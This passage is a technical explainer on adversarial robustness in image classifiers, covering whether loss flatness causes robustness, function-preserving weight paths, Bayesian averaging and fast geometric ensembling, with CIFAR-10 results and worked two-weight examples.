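Stutz and colleagues tested whether two measures of flatness depend on the scale of the weights. They halved and doubled the convolutional weights of one network, which leaves its predictions essentially unchanged because later normalisation layers cancel the scaling. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 7,936 for the halved weights, 1,990 for the originals and 505 for the doubled ones, while the worst-case flatness measure stayed between 6.48 and 6.50.

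### Flatness and robustness across training methods

The table below compares versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robust error is the share of images the network misclassifies under AutoAttack at 8/255. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so differences of about one percentage point are unreliable.

| Training method | Robust error, test | With early stopping | Robust error, training images | Average-case rise in loss | Worst-case rise in loss |
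|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 54.6% | 10.7% | 1.22 | 6.49 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 54.0% | 8.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Weight averaging | 60.0% | 53.0% | 10.0% | 1.29 | 6.00 |
| Batches of 8 images | 58.2% | 58.2% | 31.4% | 1.55 | 12.27 |
| Adam | 57.5% | 57.5% | 52.3% | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 53.4% | 15.8% | 0.57 | 2.26 |
| AWP | 54.3% | 53.6% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
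| Additional unlabelled photographs | 48.9% | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

*Only the "With early stopping" column describes networks trained with early stopping.*

Across all the networks in the study, the adversarial loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case rise and 0.54 with the worst-case rise. Within single runs of plain adversarial training, the surface became sharper as the test loss rose, so early stopping also selected a flatter point.

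Flatness of the clean loss predicted robustness much less well, with a correlation of only 0.27, and Stutz and colleagues do not expect the two to track each other. One network, trained on attacks that stopped as soon as they changed the predicted label, had a flatter clean loss than the plain network (an average-case rise of 0.11, compared with 0.21), but its robust error was 65.7%. SAM flattens the clean loss, so the strong correlation for the adversarial loss is not evidence that SAM makes a network robust.

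The 0.85 correlation also overstates the link with robust accuracy, because a network that is less confident in its mistakes has a lower adversarial loss, and changes to its weights may also raise the loss less. For example, label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class less than full probability, nearly halved both the adversarial loss on test images (from 3.91 to 2.12) and the average-case rise, but reduced robust error by only 1.6 points.

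Stutz and colleagues also measured eight networks from RobustBench, all trained with early stopping. The most robust had a robust error of 40.8% and the largest average-case rise, 0.70. The flattest had a rise of only 0.08 but a robust error of 45.8%. It was also very unconfident, with a clean loss of 1.84 even though it classified 85% of clean images correctly. These networks differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot rule out a benefit from flatness, but it shows that flatness is a poor way to rank networks that have already avoided most robust overfitting.

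### Adam, small batches and AWP

Adam reduced robust error from 62.8% to 57.5%, but plots of the adversarial loss along random weight directions look no flatter for Adam than for plain adversarial training with SGD. Both numerical measures, however, are much lower for Adam, which indicates a flatter loss. Stutz and colleagues conclude that plots are unreliable for judging flatness.

Underfitting explains Adam's result more simply than flatness does. The network misclassified 52.3% of attacked training images, so it had not fitted them closely enough to overfit much. Its clean error was also higher, at 25.8% compared with 20.2%. With early stopping, plain adversarial training had a lower robust error than Adam.

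Training on batches of 8 images instead of 128 is a clearer exception. It reduced robust error by 4.6 points, although both measures of sharpness were higher than for plain adversarial training.

AWP trains against damaging weight changes, but its adversarial loss still looks very sharp when plotted along those directions. Its worst-case rise in loss was less than half that of plain adversarial training but slightly higher than that of TRADES. AutoAugment, a data augmentation method that doesn't search for flat minima, had a worst-case rise of only 0.69 and about the same robust error as AWP. With a much smaller γ of 0.001, AWP produced a sharper network than plain adversarial training by both measures, with an average-case rise of 1.44 and a worst-case rise of 13.82, but still reduced robust error to 58.7%.

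### Averaging weights

Training tends to move back and forth around a minimum, so an average of recent weights may lie closer to its centre. The version that Stutz and colleagues tested updates a running average after every step:

average ← τ · average + (1 − τ) · current weights.

With averaging at τ = 0.9975, robust error fell from 62.8% to 60.0%, or from 54.6% to 53.0% with early stopping. The average-case rise was 1.29 with averaging and 1.22 without it, so greater flatness of the adversarial loss doesn't explain the gain, if the gain is real.

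One can also average the weights of separate networks, which researchers call a model soup. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, began with a WideResNet trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. They trained copies of it for ten more passes through the data against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks, then combined the weights as

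a · (original weights) + (1 − a) · (weights of the copy).

The shared starting point matters because averaging works only if corresponding weights play similar roles in both networks. As a moved from 1 to 0, the combined network gradually lost robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and gained robustness to attacks in the other norm. Changing this balance requires no further training.

Some soups were more robust than either ingredient, even in the norm that one of them was trained for. On CIFAR-10, the best ℓ∞ result for a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 networks came at a = 0.9, where a is the weight on the original network. On ImageNet it came at a value above 1, which is past the original network and away from the copy. Croce and colleagues did not measure flatness, and the idea that averaging finds the centre of a flat region doesn't readily explain a best point that is not between the two networks.

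Soups are also less robust to a mix of attacks than a network trained against all of them. The best soup withstood ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on 42.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47.2% for the network trained against all three. Averaging weights mostly adjusts the balance between kinds of robustness that adversarial training has already produced.

### Does flatness cause the gain?

Flatness and robustness could rise together because some other feature of training improves both. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found a similar confound in ordinary training. Their sharpness measures limit weight changes in proportion to the size of the weights, so rescaling weights between layers doesn't change the measured sharpness.

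Researchers trained 200 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, data augmentation and amounts of SAM. Among networks trained with the same augmentation, flatter ones did better on new images. Across all the networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was weak, at 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. Sharpness correlated more strongly with the learning rate.

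A higher learning rate can help or harm a network, so flatness can accompany either result. Andriushchenko and colleagues also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned images, after further training on ImageNet. Flatter versions made more errors on unusual kinds of images, such as sketches. High learning rates had moved the flatter versions further from CLIP's useful original features.

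A small regression model in the same paper shows why no single sharpness measure works for every problem. Average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is a good guide when only a few inputs matter. Worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient, which suits problems where many inputs matter about equally. The study did not include adversarial attacks, but the training methods that Stutz and colleagues compared also differ in much more than flatness.

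A later study, *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025), did test adversarially trained networks and found cases where sharper ones were more robust. It compared centralised training, in which several machines update one set of weights, with decentralised training, in which each machine has its own copy and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' copies.

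With large batches and small perturbation radii, decentralised training found flatter minima than centralised training, as Cao and colleagues' theory predicts. At larger radii it sometimes found sharper minima, yet still had higher clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Cao and colleagues attribute these gains to better optimisation, because decentralised training reduced the adversarial loss further under strong attacks. They conclude that flatness matters but does not by itself determine robustness.

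A direct test would change flatness and hold everything else fixed. AWP comes closest because it adds only a weight perturbation to an existing training method, and it often improves on early stopping. However, it also makes the training images harder to fit, which could reduce overfitting by itself. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that random weight changes as large as the weights themselves flattened the surface about as much as AWP did with γ = 0.005. AWP increased robust accuracy, but the random changes reduced it because the network could no longer fit its training images well.

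Adding a sharpness penalty to the training loss can also have different effects on networks that make identical predictions. Opazo took pairs of such networks with different last-layer weights and trained each network for one step with a penalty on relative sharpness. In 45 such tests, the penalty changed the two networks' predictions differently. Centring the last-layer weights before computing the penalty removed the discrepancy. Without that correction, researchers can mistake an effect of the choice between equivalent sets of weights for an effect of flatness. AWP has a related flaw, since adding the same vector to every class's weights can enlarge the permitted weight change without altering any prediction.

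### Preserving robustness and creating it

Without early stopping, plain adversarial training had a robust error of 10.7% on training images and 62.8% on test images, a gap of 52.1 points. AWP raised the training error to 43.1% but cut the gap to 11.2 points, so test error fell by 8.5 points to 54.3%.

Early stopping alone reduced the test error of plain adversarial training by 8.2 points, nearly as much as adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) did. In Stutz and colleagues' comparison, AWP with early stopping was only one point better than early stopping alone. In the AWP experiments, the gain was 1.4 points for the plain WideResNet and 3.1 points with TRADES.

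Closing this gap can help only if the network is already robust on its training images. Adversarial training provides that robustness, but a network trained on clean images has almost none at a radius of 8/255, so even with a flatter loss it has little to carry over to new images.

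## What happens to adversarial examples when weights change but outputs on the data do not?

Adversarial examples can move, multiply or disappear when a change of weights preserves the outputs only on the data, because the data do not determine how steeply the output changes in other directions. They all stay in place if the change preserves the output on every possible input. Preserving the outputs on the data does not in itself favour more or fewer adversarial examples. Making the network more robust requires a second objective, or an average over networks whose unwanted slopes cancel.

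### Exact symmetries

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with all the weights into and out of them, gives a different point in weight space but the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls such a change a functional symmetry, which means that f(x; w′) = f(x; w) for every input x. Other examples are rescaling one ReLU layer against the next and reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit.

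Two networks related by an exact symmetry have the same adversarial examples and the same input gradients, so PGD takes the same steps on both, apart from rounding errors. Reordering a layer's hidden units along with their weights is one such symmetry, and a layer with ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. The reordered networks can lie far apart in weight space, so a large distance between two networks' weights is not evidence that their adversarial examples differ.

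Averaging the weights of such networks can also change their outputs. The network s = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) always outputs x. Its first unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, and its second has two weights of −1. Swapping the units doesn't change the output, but averaging the weights from before and after the swap makes all four weights zero, so the output is always zero. Averaging the two networks' outputs still gives x.

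### Invariance on the data alone

Zhao and colleagues call a change of weights a data-dependent symmetry if it preserves the network's output on a chosen set of inputs. In one of their examples, a network has two layers of weights and a hidden layer that is never entirely zero. One can multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix, then adjust the second layer so that the output for one chosen input stays the same. The outputs for other inputs will usually change.

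Many such changes remain possible even with a large training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with ten class scores each, so keeping every score fixed to first order imposes at most 500,000 conditions on a small weight change. A network with 1.4 million weights therefore has at least 900,000 independent directions that meet all of them. Rescaling accounts for only one direction per hidden unit, and permutations account for none because they are discrete. Unless the network has a great many other symmetries, most of these directions change the function somewhere away from the training images.

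### The metric g = JᵀJ

To find such directions, Raghavan and Thomson measure how much a small change of weights alters the outputs. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one weight increases. A small step dw changes the outputs on x by approximately J(x)dw, and the squared length of this change is

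‖J(x)dw‖² = dwᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)dw = dwᵀg(x)dw.

The matrix g(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x) is the metric for one image, and averaging it over the training images gives the metric g for the dataset. The eigenvectors of g are perpendicular directions in weight space. A step dw of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the outputs by λt² in mean square. If λ is zero, J(x)dw is zero for every training image, because an average of squares is zero only when each square is zero.

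Moving the weights along a direction with an eigenvalue near zero barely changes the outputs on average, but it can change the output on a single image much more. With λ = 10⁻⁶, a step of length 1 changes the outputs by a root mean square of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.22 on one image and none on the other 49,999 would give the same figure.

If a network fits its data exactly and the loss is half the squared error, g equals the Hessian of the clean loss, so the invariant directions are also the flat directions of that loss. Under cross-entropy, moving in a flat direction can still change the scores a lot, for example by scaling up the last layer of a confident network.

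The metric describes only small steps. As the weights move, J changes, and a direction that was invariant at the start may not stay invariant. Following a functionally invariant path therefore requires finding a new direction at each step.

### What an invariant step does to the input gradient

Consider a network with a single score f, and a step dw for which J(x)dw = 0. The Jacobian at a nearby input x + δ is slightly different from the one at x, so the score there can change:

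J(x + δ)dw ≈ J(x)dw + δᵀ(∂²f/∂x∂w)dw = δᵀ(∂²f/∂x∂w)dw.

The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂w is a matrix of the rates at which the input gradient changes with the weights, with a row for each input value and a column for each weight. Multiplying it by the weight change dw gives a vector v, and the new input gradient is ∇ₓf + v. The gradient grows if v points the same way as the old gradient, shrinks if v is short and points the opposite way, and turns and gets slightly longer if v is perpendicular to it.

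Whenever dw is invariant to first order, so is −dw, which changes the input gradient by −v. For small steps, if one of them shrinks the gradient, the other enlarges it. The average squared length over the two is

½‖∇ₓf + v‖² + ½‖∇ₓf − v‖² = ‖∇ₓf‖² + ‖v‖².

Choosing between the two steps at random therefore makes the squared gradient larger on average. The sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which determines the damage from a small ℓ∞ attack, cannot fall on average. Both statements are exact when f is linear in the weights. In a deep network, further terms of the same size as ‖v‖² could raise or lower either average, but the invariance condition gives no reason to expect them to shrink the gradient.

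The argument also covers only small changes to the input. In the earlier network s = 1 − 5 · max(0, 100x − 51), the hidden unit's outgoing weight affects neither the score nor the input gradient at the training example, x = 0.5. But at x = 0.52, replacing the 5 with 50 lowers the score from −4 to −49, and replacing it with 0 raises the score to 1.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a network computes the score f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and every training example has x₂ = 0. One training example is (1, 0), which the network classifies correctly when f is positive. The Jacobian of f with respect to the weights is (1, 0) there, so changing w₂ doesn't affect the score. The same is true at every other training example, so w₂ is an invariant direction for the whole dataset. But the input gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing w₂ changes its second entry by the same amount.

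Let w₁ = 1, and let the attacker change each input value by up to 0.3. The worst score is

1 − 0.3(1 + |w₂|).

At w₂ = 4, the attacker lowers both inputs by 0.3 and the score falls to −0.5. The table shows the effects of this attack and of a new attack computed for each network as w₂ moves along the invariant direction.

| w₂ | Clean score | Score under the attack computed at w₂ = 4 | Score under a fresh attack |
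|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −2 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| −4 | 1 | 1.9 | −0.5 |

At w₂ = −4, the old attack raises the score to 1.9, so a test that reused old adversarial examples would rate this network the most robust of the six. But an attacker can still bring the score down to −0.5, exactly as low as before w₂ changed, by lowering x₁ and raising x₂, which puts the adversarial example on the other side of the data.

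The path from w₂ = 4 to w₂ = −4 passes through robust networks, since the point withstands every permitted attack when |w₂| is below about 2.33. But the clean score is 1 all along the path, so it doesn't distinguish the robust networks from the fragile ones. Increasing w₂ from 4 to 8 also leaves the clean score unchanged, and it makes the network more fragile.

### Free slopes in trained networks

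Real images lie near a low-dimensional surface, even though they have no input value that is always zero. For data on a smooth surface, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that a given classifier can be replaced by another function that agrees with it everywhere on the surface but has almost any chosen input gradient, except that the part of the gradient along the surface must stay the same.

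They were studying explanations, which often use the input gradient to show which parts of an input mattered. One of their examples is a loan classifier with the score 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 or −1. If tax is always 0.4 times income, then adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score doesn't change any real applicant's score. But judging by the gradient, money now matters far more than gender. The new classifier is also fragile, because understating tax by 0.002 raises the score by 2, more than the 1.8 difference between a man and a woman with the same income.

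Anders and colleagues then did something similar with deep networks, including a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. They retrained each network to keep its original outputs while a second loss term pushed its explanations towards an image of the number 42. On test images, the explanations closely resembled the target, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The researchers normalised the explanations, so the experiment shows control over the gradient's pattern but not its size, and they did not attack the networks. The experiment still shows that keeping a deep network's outputs nearly constant leaves much of its input gradient undetermined.

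Ordinary training leaves some of these slopes at their random starting values, like c in the earlier example with two inputs. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer, where only the weights into the hidden units are trained. If the data lie in a flat subspace, the parts of these weights perpendicular to it never move. With standard starting weights, the part of the input gradient perpendicular to the data almost certainly has a length of at least

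√(kℓ/(2md)),

where k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the d input dimensions are perpendicular to the data. On CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay entirely within those directions and half the units were active, the bound would be 0.48. At that slope, a score of 1 would reach zero after an ℓ2 change of about 2, while an image with every value at 0.5 has a length of 27.7.

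A large gradient at one point does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope may level off. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a small change in a single direction can flip the network's classification of any input in the subspace, but the theorem assumes that ℓ is at least 32(m − 1)ln(m²d). With the CIFAR-10 figures, this limits the network to at most eight hidden units. Real images also vary a little in the remaining directions, so training has some control over how the network behaves in those directions.

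### When averaging removes the slopes

Averaging the outputs of the networks with w₂ = 4 and w₂ = −4 gives a network with w₂ = 0. No permitted change can push its score below 0.7, although an attacker can fool either of the original networks alone. Averaging the weights gives the same result here because the score is linear in them.

Averaging two networks removes the adversarial example only if their slopes mostly cancel. Averaging networks with w₂ = 4 and w₂ = 3 leaves a slope of 3.5 and a worst score of −0.35. Even slopes of 4 and −4 don't cancel enough if the first network counts for 90% of the average, because the slope is then 3.2 and the worst score −0.26. If ten networks each have a slope of 4 or −4 at random, the size of their average slope is typically about 1.3, which is small enough to keep the worst score positive. But if every slope is 3 plus or minus 1, the average stays near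 3 no matter how many networks are included. Adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks, which suggests that their slopes have a shared part.

Bayesian neural networks average the predictions of many settings of the weights, drawn from a probability distribution called the posterior, which is based on the data and a prior assumption. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) shows that in infinitely wide networks, at any point on the data surface and for any slope perpendicular to it, one setting of the weights has that slope and another has the opposite slope. Both settings give the correct output on all the data, as with w₂ = 4 and w₂ = −4.

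They then proved that the slopes cancel exactly if the network is infinitely wide, the prior is a standard normal one, the posterior is exact and the data lie in a flat subspace. In the simplest case, the average prediction at x is a weighted sum of terms that depend only on the inner products x·xᵢ with the training inputs xᵢ. Moving x perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change these inner products, so the average prediction has no slope in that direction. The theorem applies to the perpendicular slope at points in the subspace, but doesn't cover slopes along the subspace or limit what happens at a fixed distance from it.

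In a small regression test with data on a line, averaging reduced the slopes perpendicular to the line. With 512 hidden units, the mean slope was 0.013 for a Bayesian network and 0.123 for an ordinary one. Results on images have held up much less well. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) does not dispute the theorem, but it re-ran the MNIST experiments published in support of it. For networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate method in use, robust accuracy under PGD was 2.2% instead of the reported 97.0%. For an approximation that needs less compute, it was 0.07% instead of 93.8%.

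The original attack averaged the input gradients of the separate networks. Many of the networks produced scores so large that their gradients rounded to zero, as in defensive distillation, and the code also converted scores into probabilities twice. The correct procedure is to average the predictions and then compute the gradient of the loss on that average. In Feng and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, three kinds of Bayesian ResNet-18 kept between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy under PGD, and an ordinary one kept 4.7%. Averaging may have cancelled some opposing slopes, but enough of the gradient remained for the attack to succeed.

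A defender can also switch between networks instead of averaging them. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies collections of models that are all nearly as accurate as the best one, mainly small decision trees and linear models. This condition is looser than invariance because the models' outputs may differ. When a defender detects an attack on the model in use, another model from a diverse collection will often withstand it. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness, and they note that each model remains vulnerable by itself. In the two-weight example, switching from 4 to −4 defeats the old attack, but the attacker can compute a new one. Choosing between the two networks at random for each input would still let a fixed attack succeed half the time, whereas averaging them would stop it.

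### Choosing a direction with an adversarial objective

A secondary objective L can distinguish between directions that the data treat alike. In Raghavan and Thomson's general formula, each step has a fixed length and minimises

dwᵀg dw + β dw·∇_wL.

The first term penalises changes to the outputs, the second rewards moving downhill on L, and β sets the balance. The best step is proportional to −(g + μI)⁻¹∇_wL, where I is the identity matrix. The step length determines μ, which is positive whenever some invariant direction lowers L. The matrix inverse divides the downhill gradient's component along each eigenvector of g by λ + μ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If μ is small, the step is therefore mostly along directions that hardly affect the outputs.

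To make the network more robust, we can set L to the adversarial loss. In the two-weight example with the logistic loss, the negative gradient at w = (1, 4) is (0.44, −0.19). Ordinary gradient descent would mostly raise w₁, which changes the outputs. If x₁ is 1 or −1 in every training example, the eigenvalues of g are 1 and 0, so with μ = 0.01 the step lowers w₂ about 43 times as much as it raises w₁. As w₂ decreases, the adversarial loss falls from 0.97 at w₂ = 4 to a minimum of 0.40 at w₂ = 0, which is the robust network.

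L must be computed on new adversarial examples at each step, as in adversarial training. If the adversarial example from w₂ = 4 were held fixed, the loss would keep falling as w₂ became negative, so minimizing it would make the network vulnerable to the opposite perturbation instead of removing the weakness.

The same method can replace a fragile feature with a robust one if the two carry the same information. Suppose x₂ is always a tenth of x₁. The weights (0.6, 4) and (1, 0) then give the same scores on all the data, including a score of 1 at the point (1, 0.1). If each input at that point can change by up to 0.3, the worst score is −0.38 with the first set of weights and 0.7 with the second.

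If the features vary separately, any change to the weights changes the outputs. Suppose the training points are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), both in the positive class, and w = (1, 4). The eigenvalue for w₂ is now 0.01, and setting w₂ to zero moves the scores from 1.4 and 0.6 to 1. Both predictions stay correct, and the worst score at the second point rises from −0.9 to 0.7. Requiring unchanged outputs would have ruled out this improvement. But setting w₂ to zero would reduce clean accuracy if some examples could be classified only from x₂.

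Other objectives can select a direction without computing attacks. Melamed and colleagues show that a penalty on the squared size of the weights shrinks the weight components perpendicular to the data by a constant factor at every training step, because the training loss has no gradient in those directions. Starting from smaller weights has a similar effect. In their experiments with a three-layer network, smaller starting weights moved the decision boundary further away in directions perpendicular to the data but made almost no difference to attacks along the data. An adversarial loss can act on both kinds of weakness, as far as the outputs it must preserve allow. However, Raghavan and Thomson set L to zero in their robustness experiment, so no adversarial objective guided their path.

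## Do function-preserving paths through weight space give robust networks in practice?

The published experiments give little evidence that function-preserving paths produce robust networks. An ensemble of ten networks from one functionally invariant path (FIP) did better on adversarial images than other ensembles, but those images came from an attack on a different network. In a separate study of paths with low clean loss, the adversarial loss under white-box attacks rose between the two ends.

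### The FIP algorithm

An FIP changes a network's weights step by step while keeping its outputs on chosen data nearly constant. The idea goes back to *Solving hybrid machine learning tasks by traversing weight space geodesics* (Raghavan and Thomson, 2021), which applied it to three problems, including the search for accurate networks between two separately trained ones. Raghavan and Thomson published the full algorithm as a preprint in 2022 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2024. Caltech, where they developed the algorithm, presented it mainly as a remedy for catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do an old task when it learns a new one.

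The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start from a trained network and choose the images on which its outputs should stay the same.
2. Estimate how much small changes of the weights would alter those outputs, using the metric g.
3. Among all steps of a fixed length, find the one that minimises the change in the outputs plus β times the change in a secondary objective L.
4. Take the step, then recompute g and the gradient of L at the new weights.
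5. Repeat, saving networks along the way.

For a network with 1.4 million weights, g has about 2 × 10¹² entries, too many to store comfortably. But the third step requires only dwᵀg dw, the average squared change in the outputs, which one can estimate by running the network before and after a trial step.

The secondary objective, L, determines where the path leads. When a network is learning a new task, L is the loss on that task, and the metric limits changes to the network's outputs on the old one. When the goal is a smaller network, L can measure the distance to a network with a given share of its weights set to zero.

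When L is zero, as in the robustness experiment, leaving the weights unchanged would preserve the outputs perfectly, so the weights move only because the step length is fixed. The algorithm takes whichever step of that length changes the outputs least.

That step can be useless if it follows an exact symmetry, such as multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by a positive factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) traces flat valleys in the loss surface to such symmetries. Ten networks from one such valley would all compute the same function, so averaging their outputs would change nothing.

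### The robustness experiment

Raghavan and Thomson started with a VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92% on clean images and 37% on images altered by PGD. They then followed a path from this network, sampled ten networks along it and averaged their outputs.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the PGD images |
|---|---|
| One VGG16 | 37% |
| Ten independently trained networks | about 35% |
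| Fast geometric ensembling | 41.7% |
| Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) | 43.84% |
| Ten networks from one FIP | 55.61% |

*The figure for independently trained networks follows from the gap that Raghavan and Thomson report.*

Something about the networks on the path made these particular images less harmful to them. Averaging alone does not explain the gain, because the ten independent networks did no better than the single VGG16. Distance in weight space does not explain it either, since separately trained networks usually lie far apart.

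Raghavan and Thomson computed the images on a surrogate network, not on the ensemble, and they do not give the perturbation radius in the main text of the preprint. White-box PGD at 8/255 leaves an ordinary network with almost no accuracy, so the 37% suggests that either the radius was much smaller or the images lost some of their effect in transfer. For comparison, an ordinary network in Wei and colleagues' experiments kept 39.6% accuracy under white-box PGD at 1/255.

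ADP came second in the table, although Tramèr and colleagues had broken the defence completely. A defence can therefore score high on transferred images and still have no robust accuracy.

### Low coherence with the surrogate

Raghavan and Thomson attribute the gain partly to the ensemble's low coherence with the surrogate, meaning that their input gradients point in rather different directions. This explains well why a transfer attack fails, but a white-box attacker doesn't need the surrogate.

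A fresh attack follows the signs of the network's own input gradient, and a transferred attack follows the signs of the surrogate's. If the entries of both gradients are normally distributed, the transferred attack lowers the score by about c times as much as the fresh one, where c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. For example, when c = 0.2, the transferred attack lowers the score by about a fifth as much.

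A path can lower c in more than one way. Turning the gradient away from the surrogate's, without changing its length, weakens the transferred attack but leaves a fresh attack as strong as before. Adding slopes that the surrogate lacks leaves the transferred attack as damaging as before and makes a fresh attack more damaging. The rise from 37% to 55.61% suggests that the path did more than add slopes, but we can't tell from it how steep the remaining slopes are.

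Averaging can weaken a white-box attack if the members' gradients partly cancel. If ten networks have gradients of equal length and the cosine between any two of them is r, their average has

√((1 + 9r)/10)

times that length. This is 95% of the original length for r = 0.9, 74% for r = 0.5 and 32% for r = 0, when all the gradients are perpendicular.

Even perpendicular gradients would probably not be enough at the standard radius of 8/255. The ordinary network that kept 39.6% accuracy at 1/255 kept only 8.9% at 2/255. If its slope were cut to 32% of its original value, it would have those accuracies at about 3.2/255 and 6.3/255 instead, so its accuracy at 8/255 would still be below 9%. This estimate is rough because it treats the networks as linear around each image, but it gives an idea of how much the gradients must cancel for this kind of defence to work.

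Opposing slopes would cancel more completely, but a path with L = 0 reaches them only by chance. In the two-weight network from the previous section, ten samples starting at w₂ = 4 and decreasing in steps of 0.8 have an average w₂ of 0.4, and the averaged network withstands every permitted attack. With steps of 1.6, the average is −3.2, and the averaged network withstands the attack computed at the start of the path but not a new one computed against it.

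### What the three tests leave open

The preprint's main text does not report a white-box attack on the ensemble, which is its most important omission. Such an attack would be straightforward and take about ten times as much computation as attacking one network. Until someone compares adversarial examples made against the ensemble itself with those made against the surrogate, the result could mean either that the ensemble is less vulnerable or that it is vulnerable to different examples.

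Results from similar ensembles make a large real gain in robustness unlikely. The Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues attacked also average many weight settings that fit the same data, and they were about as fragile as an ordinary network. This evidence is only indirect, because an FIP samples its networks differently, but it shows that averaging networks that agree on the data is not enough to ensure robustness.

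Because the main text gives no attack radius, a reader can't compare 55.61% with the scores on RobustBench, or check that accuracy falls to chance once the radius lets the attacker turn every image grey. The comparison between ensembles covers only PGD images. Testing both the original VGG16 and the ensemble on ℓ2 changes, rotations and altered colours would show whether the path had increased vulnerability to any of these changes.

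The experiment does show, more narrowly, that networks on an FIP can respond quite differently to adversarial images from a surrogate while staying close to the original network on ordinary data. That might help against an attacker who has a single surrogate and knows nothing about the defence. An attacker who knows the method could train another VGG16, follow a path from it and attack the average of the resulting networks. This would be a more demanding transfer test than the one in the preprint.

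### Mode connectivity

The fast geometric ensemble in the comparison comes from research on paths between separately trained networks. Researchers once pictured such networks as isolated low points, or modes, of the loss surface, because the straight line between two of them usually passes through regions of high loss. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that simple curves between modes can avoid these regions, a property called mode connectivity.

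Their smooth version of the curve joins two trained networks with weights w₁ and w₂:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the weights φ(t) move from w₁ to w₂ along a curve whose shape depends on θ. Each training step picks a random t, computes the clean loss of the network with weights φ(t) on a batch of images, and adjusts θ slightly to reduce that loss, keeping w₁ and w₂ fixed.

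For two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, test error reached 90% at the middle of the straight line between them, no better than guessing. Along the trained curves, training loss and test error stayed almost constant. Many such curves exist. In one test, two paths between the same endpoints had bends 29.6 units apart, while the endpoints were 50 units apart. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) later showed that low-loss regions with several dimensions connect many separately trained networks.

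A curve can keep the loss low without keeping the outputs constant, so networks on such a curve may disagree about individual images. Garipov and colleagues confirmed this by averaging the predictions of the network at one end with those of a second network on the curve. On CIFAR-100, the averaged pair became as accurate as an averaged pair of independently trained networks once the second network was 40% of the way along. Rescaling the weights alone could not have produced this improvement.

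### Fast geometric ensembling

Fast geometric ensembling uses the same observation without constructing a curve. It trains one network for about 80% of the usual time, then repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles of two to four passes through the data. The high rate moves the weights some distance, and the low rate brings the loss back down. Saving the weights each time the rate is lowest gives several accurate networks whose predictions can be averaged.

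The method was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images. It reduced the test error of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 from 27.4% to 25.7% in the time it takes to train one network. Garipov and colleagues suggested that paths of accurate networks might also help defend against attacks if a different network answered each of an attacker's queries. They did not test this, and an attacker could respond by finding one change to an image that works on average over the path.

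In Raghavan and Thomson's comparison, fast geometric ensembling scored about seven points higher than ten independent networks. Yet its members tend to be less diverse than independently trained networks. Two of its ResNet-164 networks gave different predictions on 14.57% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 19.97% for two independently trained ones. These robustness and diversity results come from different datasets and architectures, so the comparison is only suggestive, but disagreement on ordinary images looks like a poor guide to an ensemble's performance on adversarial ones.

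### Adversarial loss along the path

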